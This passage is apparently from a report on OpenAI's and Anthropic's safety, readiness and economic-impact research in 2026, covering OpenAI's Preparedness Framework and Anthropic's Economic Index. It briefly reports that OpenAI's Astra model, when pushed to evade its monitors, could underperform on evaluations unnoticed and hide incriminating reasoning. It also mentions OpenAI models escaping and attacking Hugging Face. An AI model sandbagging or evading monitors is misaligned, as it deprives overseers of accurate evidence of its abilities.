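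OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Axios reported that a limited set of organisations would get access first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

It isn't clear that OpenAI complied with version 2, which required it to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted some of its work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training and evaluation under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, it restarted the large training run it had paused for future versions of Astra. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but it didn't.

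OpenAI could reply that the halt applies only until it has specified safeguards, and that it did so in August by writing new security requirements. That is a fair reading of the text, and the new controls were extensive and expensive. But outsiders have little to check them against. For High capability, version 2 has an appendix of security practices and examples of safeguards. For Critical, *Path to Astra* explains what safeguards must achieve, such as "robustly" preventing malicious use, but doesn't give a pass mark. Nothing in the framework determines whether 91.5 per cent is good enough. OpenAI also did not disclose what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended in its announcements that August and on 1 September.

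However, OpenAI did delay its most capable model, at considerable cost, because of a threshold it had written into the framework more than a year earlier. Without the threshold, somebody would have had to argue for a delay from scratch, against the people waiting to launch.

The framework's next version will probably cover training more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power, but describes that as an aspiration for now.

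### The reported end of the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The team had tested for catastrophic risks and also designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the newspaper's report for The Next Web, OpenAI divided this work by subject among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

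An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web the following day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but said neither side disputed that the work had been divided among senior staff.

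The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin's more important claim was that no single team could now see the whole picture. That may be too strong, since Jain oversees all three areas and the Safety Advisory Group should still receive every report. But the three areas OpenAI listed are exactly its tracked categories, and OpenAI did not say in its statement who was responsible for sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards, which could distort the results in all three.

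The framework doesn't prevent such a reorganisation. The 2023 version made the Preparedness team responsible for technical research, evaluation and forecasting, and for reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. Version 2 doesn't name the team. If the Financial Times had the date right, the new arrangement was about a week old when OpenAI warned about Astra, so the change evidently did not stop the tests from working. It is harder to tell whether the divided staff would notice a danger that falls between their subjects.

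### What the tests miss

Some of the gaps are in the tests themselves. OpenAI worries about leaked answers, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, may become a more serious problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that, when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without them noticing. Astra was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol overall, and the sandbagging and reasoning results came largely from tests in which it had instructions to hide. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of low ability if the model could have produced it on purpose. The framework's answer is either to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

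Better tests of this kind would still miss most of what happens once people start using a model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what a model does on its own, the human interaction layer covers its effects on the people who use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on institutions, the economy and society. For misinformation, evaluators could check how often a model makes false statements, whether its users believe them, and whether people's trust in public information declines. Weidinger and her colleagues found that most existing evaluations covered only the capability layer.

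That is still largely true of the Preparedness Framework. Some of its thresholds do refer to people. The High threshold in biology, for example, depends on how much a model helps someone with basic training. To measure that directly, researchers would have to give the model to such people and compare them with others who lacked it. The automated tests that OpenAI requires for every model use proxies instead, and laboratory studies are among the optional deep dives. The framework also suggests studying whether human reviewers understand a monitor's warnings and act on them in time, which would test how people interact with OpenAI's safeguards rather than how the model affects its users.

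OpenAI examines the outer layers in other ways. It studies how its products affect users' emotional well-being, and under the *Frontier Governance Framework* it draws on market analyses, outside research and monitoring after release. It has not set thresholds in advance for these layers, however. If a study found that a model made its users lonelier, OpenAI might well change the model, but the Preparedness Framework would not require it to.

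A change in how people use a model can matter even when its capabilities stay the same. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A person who consults Astra twice a day and a person who leaves a dot in charge of their correspondence use the same underlying model, so a test of its cyber skills would not distinguish between the two uses. The difference might still be considerable for their employers and the people who write to them.

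Outside evaluators have so far concentrated on the inner layer too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This partly provides the independent auditing that Brundage wants, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication, but the assessments do not cover how the models affect users or institutions.

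It may be unreasonable to expect a lab to test for systemic effects before a release. These effects depend on millions of users and on other companies' models, and many appear only after people have used the model for a while. Weidinger and colleagues thought that governments and other public bodies should take on more of this layer of evaluation. A model could therefore put a great many people out of work without coming near any of OpenAI's three tracked thresholds, and the Safety Advisory Group would have no grounds under the framework to recommend against releasing it.

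## OpenAI's Mission Alignment team and economic research

Joshua Achiam's Mission Alignment team and the economists under Ronnie Chatterji took over the AGI Readiness team's work. Both groups studied how AI would affect the world and explained it to the public, so it is hard to separate their preparation for AGI from OpenAI's public relations.

### A team to explain the mission

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead the new Mission Alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team was named for OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Data Phoenix reports that OpenAI described the team as a support function and gave it the job of helping employees and the public understand the mission and the impact of AI. It had six or seven members. According to his biography on OpenAI's forum, Achiam supported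 the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission".

Besides evangelizing, Achiam did some research. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded talk, he said he had concentrated on how AI might affect international security, how charities could make better use of it, and what new kinds of risk current safety frameworks might not cover. The last subject is clearly readiness work, since a lab can't test for a risk that nobody has thought of. Achiam had started out in technical safety research, but he moved away from it as he came to think that what counts as safe depends partly on which risks a society is willing to accept, and that people have to settle this by talking to each other.

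OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees elsewhere in the company. Achiam became chief futurist.

### The chief futurist

Achiam's new role was closer to readiness work than his old one. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he said he would study how the world will change in response to "AI, AGI, and beyond". He had one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in America's national laboratories and intelligence agencies. They hoped to publish an essay roughly every two weeks on AI's social, economic, scientific or security effects. Achiam also wanted to argue for the public interest when OpenAI discussed internally how to release its technology.

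One of Achiam's main subjects was test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. A model that uses more of it can often give a better answer. Achiam compared this to chess, where a program that searches ten moves ahead will probably beat one that searches only five. If governments take strategic advice from AI, the country with more computing power may come up with better plans. Its rivals then have a reason to catch up, and may feel threatened if they can't. He wanted researchers to work out how to calm such a crisis, much as strategists did for nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. In a paper on international security, he, Pruet and two colleagues argued that the wide disagreement over how fast AI will advance is itself dangerous, because it makes governments more likely to miscalculate.

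No product team needed any of this, but Achiam announced his post in the newsletter of Global Affairs, the department that promotes OpenAI's policy positions, and a member of its staff interviewed him on the forum. Some of his conclusions also suited the company. In discussing how society could become more resilient, he called democratization "a critical pillar", meaning that people should have access to AI tools and know how to use them. He gave the example of IBM, whose shares had fallen by about 10 per cent on talk that AI could soon write COBOL, the old programming language behind many financial systems. He suspected that IBM might eventually gain, because its experts could use the same tools. He may be right about IBM, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in wider access to AI because it sells that access. He also said that he personally favoured new or larger social safety nets, which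 is harder to attribute to commercial interest.

In July 2026 Achiam announced that he would leave on the 24th, after less than six months in the post. *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026) reports that he gave no particular reason, saying only that he had been thinking about leaving for a long time and that people could also pursue the mission outside a frontier lab. OpenAI had not named a successor.

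### Confusion with alignment research

Many reports treated Mission Alignment as a safety team. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, discussed its closure alongside that of Superalignment. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, described the team's purpose as concerning the company's AI models. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, went furthest, writing that the move to chief futurist had taken Achiam off front-line product safety and ended his power to review new products before launch.

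Achiam probably never had that power. Neither he nor OpenAI mentioned it when describing the team, and the Preparedness Framework assigns that review to the Safety Advisory Group. He may still have influenced some launches informally.

The mistake is understandable because "alignment" normally refers to technical work on models, whereas this team was concerned with whether the company, its staff and the public understood OpenAI's purpose. Achiam also had a reputation for caring about safety. He testified in Musk's lawsuit that Musk had once called him a jackass in an argument about it, and colleagues gave him a golden statue of a jackass to commemorate the insult. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) later counted him, alongside the head of safety systems, among departures from the safety and alignment teams, which is a fair description of his career but not of his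 last two jobs.

### The dispute over the economists

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of the economic research team had resigned, including Tom Cunningham, who left that September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he wrote in an internal farewell message that the team was caught between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". DigiconAsia's *Economist’s real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) adds that the company had scaled back studies of which jobs were vulnerable.

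OpenAI answered that its economists still published rigorous analysis useful to policymakers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had written in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems.

The evidence is decent but thin. The other outlets were all repeating WIRED, so there is only one independent report, and its sources were anonymous. But Cunningham was in a position to know. He had co-authored OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, and *Tom Cunningham*, published by METR, shows that he later worked on measuring AI capabilities at METR. His complaint also resembles the one Brundage had made a year earlier about limits on publishing. Outsiders haven't seen the unpublished work, so they can't tell whether OpenAI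 held studies back because they were unwelcome or because they weren't very good.

Kwon's memo doesn't really answer the allegation, since a company can publish research on a problem while it works on solutions. If economists had to wait until they had a solution, the most worrying findings would probably take the longest to come out, because they concern the problems that are hardest to solve.

Gizmodo, again relying on WIRED, says that Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who has a reputation as a "master of disaster". Lehane's job is to win support for OpenAI's positions, so an economist who reports bad news could make their boss's job harder. This doesn't show that Lehane ever changed a finding.

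Chatterji has done both kinds of work. He signed the introduction to a workforce blueprint that OpenAI (2025) published in October. The introduction calls for more research into how people use AI, and the proposals that follow declare that access to AI should be a right. A month earlier, OpenAI (2025) had argued for "AI as a Right at Work" in a paper on jobs, but declined to predict how many jobs would be lost by what date.

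### What the economists have published

Some of the team's results are good for business. For example, shortly before the dispute became public, the team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, from April 2026, combines exposure, meaning how much of a job's work AI could do, with two other factors. Economists often rank jobs by exposure, but Chatterji called it "too blunt a measure" on its own. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* explains the factor that depends on demand. If AI makes software cheaper, businesses may want so much more of it that they employ more engineers. Cheaper management would create few extra jobs for chief executives, because each company needs only one.

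With these factors included, the team put 18 per cent of American jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term. Morningstar reported this as "just 18%" in a story about OpenAI pushing back against gloomier forecasts, and added that the economists thought reorganisation or growth more likely than job losses. National Review called the same figure nearly one in five. OpenAI's economists warned against both overstating the immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. The second warning suggests that the company wasn't only trying to calm people down, but the same passage lists continuing to develop and release more advanced models among the things OpenAI is doing to help.

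OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, also from 2026, has the least welcome material. It raises three dangers:

- if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents, AI could add to the advantages they already have
- if some workers direct agents while agents manage others, differences in income and autonomy could grow
- established routes into professions may erode before new ones appear

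The danger about large institutions is also an argument for wider access, so it fits what OpenAI was already saying. The danger about professions fits less well, because a law graduate may have an excellent AI subscription and still have no way to become a lawyer if firms no longer hire juniors.

The team has also used data on individuals, businesses and OpenAI's own employees to study how people move from chatting with AI to delegating whole tasks to it. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that senior staff and heavy users had mostly moved to the coding agent. This helps with planning because an employer might reorganise a department around agents long before most of the public has tried one.

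### The 2026 policy proposals

In April 2026, OpenAI published a paper on what it wants governments to do. The paper's web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), says that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence.

The paper proposes letting people keep their benefits when they change employers, and running trials of a 32-hour week, which would give workers some of the gains from AI as free time. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once* also describes safety nets that would expand automatically once disruption passed a preset level.

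AI could strain programmes that depend on payroll taxes, because those taxes would bring in less if companies replaced workers with software, just as more people needed help. OpenAI suggests a public wealth fund. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* adds that data centres would pay their own energy costs and generate local tax revenue. *OpenAI Unveils Vision for the Intelligence Age and AI Economy*, from the less established site shtefai, also mentions robot taxes and a shift in corporate taxation.

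The proposals on resilience include a stronger market for auditing AI, a system for reporting incidents, more public say in how powerful systems are governed, and faster expansion of the electricity grid.

The automatic safety nets are the best idea here. They would work rather like the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, because lawmakers would decide how to respond before an emergency. They would need a measure of disruption that people trust. AI companies hold some of the most up-to-date data on how businesses use AI, but a government that used OpenAI's figures to trigger payments would depend on a company with a stake in the result.

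The paper is fairly generous for a piece of advocacy. Its proposals on audits and energy bills would cost OpenAI money, although a bigger grid and a "right to AI" would help the company. OpenAI received more than 400 responses, and its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants in August to 14 projects at independent organisations to test, challenge and build on the proposals.

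### Who does this work at the end of 2026

The closest equivalent to Brundage's old team is now Strategic Futures. Its head, Dean Ball, had advised the Trump White House on AI. He told Axios, in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), that he would work on frontier AI policy and OpenAI's internal governance. He had often criticised both the industry and the government, and Kwon said it was good that they wouldn't always agree. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) was more cynical, pointing out that OpenAI was about to go public and was recruiting "for the rules as hard as for the research".

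Both views could be right. *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a critical campaign group, quotes Ball as saying that the team's public-facing work would include proposals for legislation. The team reports to Kwon. Brundage's group had also combined advice to the company with public policy work, but drafting laws that OpenAI wants passed is closer to lobbying.

Strategic Futures also has a blog, Intelligence Age. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) said the team wanted to work out how a free society should change to protect people's rights and agency as AI advances. In November, Ball (2026) argued in *The Silent Consensus* that urgent problems such as the latest wave of software flaws would keep crowding out longer-term questions, and that somebody had to ask those questions anyway. *The future of the firm*, by Asirvatham and Mokski, considers whether AI will give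 workers more or less control over their jobs and whether pay will become more unequal. All three pieces carry a notice that they reflect their authors' views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

OpenAI's website lists the blog separately from Global Affairs and lists economic research under research. The branding separates the blog from Global Affairs less clearly, because Global Affairs had already used the blog's name in OpenAI's *Introducing the Intelligence Age*, which presented the company's first television advertisement, shown during the 2025 Super Bowl.

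The economic research team continues under Chatterji. The OpenAI Foundation has begun its own work on who gains from AI, which it describes in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*.

### Telling research from advocacy

Readers can start by checking whether the data and method are public. The jobs study is fairly easy to assess because its method is clear enough for someone to dispute how it treats demand. Studies of ChatGPT conversations are harder to assess. OpenAI has good privacy reasons for not releasing the conversations, but other economists then have to trust how it handled them. An essay like Ball's contains little data, so readers can judge the argument for themselves.

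It is harder to find out whether unfavourable results can be published. *The Participation Economy* shows that some can, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company has left out. It would help if the economists announced their studies before they had the results. If they said in January that they would measure layoffs among OpenAI's business customers and had published nothing by December, people would know to ask why.

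It also matters who approves publication. In OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, the economists explain how they choose topics and promise to "measure and inform, but not overclaim", but they don't explain who can stop a paper. OpenAI could let lawyers and privacy staff check papers for confidential material while giving Lehane's department no say over the conclusions. OpenAI would give up very little by doing this, and it would address much of Cunningham's complaint.

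OpenAI may have settled on a policy before its staff did the research. The company was calling access to AI a right in September 2025, and the next year its researchers warned about the dangers of unequal access. They may well be right, but if OpenAI published a finding that wider access had made incomes less equal, that would be much stronger evidence of independence, because it would contradict the company's stated policy.

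## The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company, in March 2026. Co-founder Jack Clark leads it and took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. A separate team handles policy advocacy, whereas OpenAI's economists reportedly answer to its chief global affairs officer.

### Three teams under one head

The Institute brought together three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI in practice, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Together they had about 30 people at launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

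Anthropic announced three founding hires. Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind who was then a fellow at Yale Law School, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia, took leave to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined to connect the economists' work with the training of models. The Institute was also starting projects to forecast AI progress and to study how powerful AI will interact with the legal system.

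OpenAI gave capability testing and readiness work to different teams, but at the Anthropic Institute, Clark oversees both. If his red team found that a model could break into hospital networks, it could take the finding to close colleagues who study how society could cope.

Anthropic's Public Policy team, under Sarah Heck, works on subjects where the company "has defined priorities and perspectives", such as export controls, model transparency and protecting households from higher energy bills. That description nearly defines policy advocacy, so the stated division between the team and the Institute is clear.

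Clark's own role is less clear. In September he told NPR that slowing AI down was a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, 2026). In such a problem, every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do it alone. A month later, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok, he declared that the singularity had arrived and called for stricter regulation and for slowing the technology if necessary, according to Huxiu's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026). These may be sensible conclusions from the Institute's research, but his audience could not easily tell whether he was speaking as the head of a research group or as a co-founder of Anthropic.

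### The agenda of May 2026

On 7 May, Anthropic (2026) published the questions that the Institute wants to answer, in four parts:

- economic diffusion: if three people can do work that used to take 300, what happens to the size and number of companies? If AI does the work of paralegals and junior analysts, how does anyone become a senior one?
- threats and resilience: does AI give attackers a lasting advantage over defenders in cybersecurity and biology? Can insurers and others put a price on a risk before it arrives?
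- AI systems in the wild: when much of a population consults the same few models, do its beliefs and ways of solving problems become more alike? Could the law treat an agent that runs without oversight as naval law treats an abandoned ship?
- AI-driven R&D: how can people keep control over AI systems that develop their own successors? Which sciences will AI speed up first, and which human problems will therefore have to wait?

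The Frontier Red Team will pursue many of the questions about threats, and Societal Impacts will concentrate on the third part. Some of the questions suit a lab well, such as whether Anthropic's users are starting to write alike. Another question is how people find meaning when paid work becomes scarce. Anthropic has no special knowledge of this, and the Institute proposes to look at past and present populations for whom work has been scarce or optional.

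### Rehearsals, hotlines and dials

The most unusual parts of the agenda concern institutions that don't exist yet. Anthropic poses research questions about all of them but doesn't promise to build any.

One is a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Anthropic has in mind a tabletop exercise, where participants work through an imagined crisis and decide what to do at each stage. It wants the exercise to really test how lab leaders, boards and governments make decisions. For example, a lab's staff might report that the pace of research has doubled in a month. The chief executive would have to decide whether to pause, the directors whether to believe him, and officials would have to find out whether they have the legal power to intervene. A board's power to reverse a release is of little use if the directors hear about a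 problem three weeks late, and a rehearsal could reveal such a delay before a real crisis.

Anthropic also asks what would be the AI equivalent of the Cold War hotline between the American president and the Kremlin. A hotline for an AI crisis could connect two governments, a company and a government, or two companies. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows why a line between companies might be useful, since Hugging Face was the victim and OpenAI was best placed to stop the attack. Installing a phone line is easier than agreeing in advance who answers it, what they may disclose to a competitor, and what they can switch off.

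To know when to hold such a conversation, somebody has to measure how fast AI research is moving. Anthropic calls this "telemetry for AI R&D" and hopes it could give early warning of recursive self-improvement. The Institute's economists have started by studying their own company. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

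That number may overstate how much work the agents do. The study also found that agents spend 80 per cent of an interactive session waiting for a person to reply, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit*, a newsletter guide to the study (Dominguez, 2026). If the six hours include this waiting, the agents actively work for little more than one hour per human hour. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Agent hours are therefore a poor warning signal by themselves. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement uses a better measure, the time it takes to produce a new generation of models.

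The last proposal concerns how fast AI spreads. Central banks restrain inflation with interest rates and with announcements about where rates are heading. Anthropic asks whether AI companies, acting as an industry and together with governments, could have similar "dials" for how fast AI spreads through each sector, and whether using them would benefit the public. Anthropic doesn't describe a specific dial, but one might be a cap on the agent time that law firms can buy, which regulators would raise as the firms found new ways to train juniors.

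The comparison with central banks is a bit generous. A central bank controls the supply of its currency, but a law firm that reached its cap with Claude could run an open-weight model on its own computers. Rival companies that agreed to restrict supply would also risk breaking competition law, so governments would have to do more than take part. The cap would make people who can't afford a lawyer today wait longer for cheap legal help.

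Still, Anthropic evidently takes the idea of pacing seriously. Its *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (June 2026) warns that if AI replaces human labour across most of the economy, retraining and job matching may not restore full employment, and policymakers would then have to consider "the pace of AI rollout". Windfall Trust reports that the company would support slowing AI development if workers were displaced faster than the economy could adjust and the slowdown applied equally to every firm. The second condition makes commercial sense, but it means that Anthropic has not promised to slow down on its own.

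### How the Economic Index works

Most of the Institute's evidence about jobs starts with the Anthropic Economic Index, which turns records of how people use Claude into statistics about work. The researchers sample conversations from Claude's apps and from the API, where Anthropic (2026) sees mostly business use. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Claude itself classifies the transcripts, judging for instance whether a conversation was for work and how long the task would have taken without AI.

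The researchers then match the conversations to O*NET, a database that lists the tasks involved in about 800 American occupations. Anthropic combines these matches with estimates of what AI could do in theory to estimate how exposed each occupation is. Teachers come out as less exposed than people whose whole job can be done remotely, because AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom.

The Index also separates automation from augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document", and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. The January 2026 edition found slightly more augmentation than automation. Axios reports that workers in 49 per cent of jobs could by then use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36 per cent in early 2025. Use was still quite concentrated. Of the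 more than 3,000 work tasks Anthropic counted, the ten most common made up 24 per cent of the sampled conversations.

For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and began to classify what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 per cent of conversations in the chat and Cowork apps, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People therefore delegate much more of the same task when the software is built for delegation, which suggests that forecasts based on chat alone will underestimate automation.

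Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and matched about 9,700 responses to the respondents' usage records. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their own jobs in that time, but over a third saw a greater than 60 per cent chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

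That last finding is convenient for Anthropic, which sells AI that people can delegate tasks to. Enthusiasm for AI could explain it, since people who like AI are more likely both to delegate tasks to it and to expect good things from it. The economists checked whether early adopters were driving the result and found they were not, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out enthusiasm as the explanation.

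The survey's respondents are also unrepresentative of workers in general, as Anthropic acknowledges. About 30 per cent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, and only 12 per cent were women. The usage records cover only Claude, so an occupation whose members prefer ChatGPT will look less exposed than it is. The researchers also cannot be sure who is making a request. For example, a request to check a lease is a lawyer's task, but it may come from a tenant.

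Researchers can't tell from usage records alone whether anyone lost a job or a pay rise, so they have to combine them with other data. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) did this for 321 occupations, comparing how wages and employment changed in those with high and low scores on the Index. Real wage growth in the high-scoring occupations fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. They infer that employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. Their method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is doubtful in the years after the pandemic. The largest drop, 24.3 per cent, was among service workers, whose wages could have changed for many other reasons.

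Overall figures can also hide effects on young workers. Work Shift, a newsletter about education and employment, describes research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford on workers aged 22 to 25. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among similar workers in less exposed occupations. The researchers could not establish that AI was the cause. But Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, points in the same direction, with people describing reduced hiring but few layoffs. Slower hiring hurts people who don't have a job yet, and it doesn't appear in redundancy notices.

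In May, Anthropic promised to release more detailed Index data more often so that it could act as an early warning. In mid-November, Anthropic still listed the Index's last update as 26 June. The economists had published several other studies in the meantime, but an index that goes nearly five months without an update could miss the start of a sharp downturn.

### Retraining and the $200 million fund

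If people lose their jobs to AI, the most popular remedy is to train them for new ones. To find out whether this would work, David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, combined the results of 56 randomised American studies and also looked at experiments in Europe. On average, offering someone a training place raised their chance of being in work by two to three percentage points and their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person. (Work Shift gives slightly lower averages, of about two points and $800.)

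The programmes roughly break even overall, and the government gets back more than half of what it spends through extra taxes and lower benefit payments. But they are much too weak for a crisis. Roodman and Massenkoff write that the impacts "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

A few sector programmes do far better. They work with employers in a growing industry, screen applicants intensively, and place people directly into jobs, and some have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. But attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because it can take years to build relationships with local employers. The studies also mostly covered young and low-income jobseekers, who trained for about six months to become nursing aides, welders or IT support technicians. An accountant who loses her job to an AI agent might need years of retraining to recover her old income,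 and these programmes aren't designed for workers like her.

Other evidence supports this gloomy view. Jacobs and Canedy analysed over 23 million records from the main American workforce programme between 2017 and 2023. The programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and many participants went back to their old field. Retraining gives a former clerk little protection from AI if it leads back to clerical work.

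Roodman and Massenkoff recommend rapidly expanding one of the best programmes for a particular group of workers and measuring the results carefully. Anthropic has set aside money for experiments on this scale. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), from July, commits $200 million to outside research in five areas:

- how employers introduce AI, including trials that compare systems designed with workers against ones imposed from above
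- retraining, job placement and education, including new ways to build expertise if AI takes over junior tasks
- income support for people whose unemployment may last, such as longer trials of unconditional payments that people could live on
- giving workers a stake in the gains from AI before disruption arrives, for example through capital accounts or dividends
- public investment, including guaranteed jobs and paid work in teaching, libraries or community health

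Anthropic suggests another sort of fire drill for retraining, in which a whole American state would rapidly expand selected programmes for jobseekers. This would test the weakness that Roodman and Massenkoff found, because a programme that works for 500 people may fail with 50,000.

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could support roughly seven to forty projects. It won't directly support anything below $1 million, and individuals can't apply in their own names. In 2025, Anthropic had launched a programme with grants of up to $50,000 and encouraged PhD students to apply. The company found many small grants hard to manage and thought that large ones would achieve more.

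That is probably right for income support, where a trial has to pay many people for years before anyone learns much. But a few large institutions will receive most of the money, and a research centre with a $30 million grant may hesitate to criticise its donor. A doctoral student with $20,000 has less to lose and could have checked the Index's classifications cheaply.

### From findings to decisions

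Anthropic wrote in May that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". The company might publish data it would otherwise have kept private, or change how it releases technology. The Institute's work should also become an important input for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board and is meant to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees helped develop the research agenda. Separately, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* states that the team's findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and better products.

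These arrangements are looser than OpenAI's compulsory reports to its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic only "expects" the trustees to use the Institute's work. Neither the launch statement nor the agenda requires anyone to consult the Institute before a release, or to reply when it raises a concern.

A few decisions seem to have followed from the Institute's research. The best example of a changed release is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to prepare software defenders, which drew on analyses of cyber threats. However, the Frontier Red Team existed before the Institute, so Anthropic might well have done the same without the Institute. The $200 million fund also grew out of the company's economic work, since it is partly meant to test proposals from the June policy framework.

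In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would hold 5 per cent of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and could receive more as the company grew. It gave job disruption as an example of what the fund might address, and said that "bolder approaches may be needed" than the $200 million because of the pace of AI progress. The Institute studies that pace, but everyone at Anthropic can also see it directly. The fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

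It is hard to find a case in which the Institute's economic or social research is known to have made Anthropic delay a product, restrict a sale or hire differently. Hiring would be a natural place to start, since Anthropic urges employers to redesign early-career jobs around AI and not to cut staff by default. Yet Dominguez reports that the junior share of Anthropic's own technical hires fell from 27 per cent to 9 per cent. The company may still be hiring plenty of juniors, because their number can rise while their share falls. Even so, Anthropic is now contributing to a problem the Institute has raised, which is where future experts will come from if nobody trains them.

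### Studying one's own employer

Anthropic's main argument for having an Institute is that it has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". The company has long argued that safety researchers need close contact with the most advanced models, and it now applies the same reasoning to research on society.

The study of its workforce is good evidence for this. The researchers interviewed 17 employees and used personnel records, agent activity, calendars, Slack messages and the scorecards that managers fill in after job interviews. No outside economist could have collected all of this data. The results could also be useful beyond Anthropic, because other employers may face the same bottleneck of human attention in a year or two. But Anthropic could also be a misleading guide for them, because it builds the tools, its staff are unusually keen on them, and it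 was growing fast. A hospital or a town council might adopt agents very differently.

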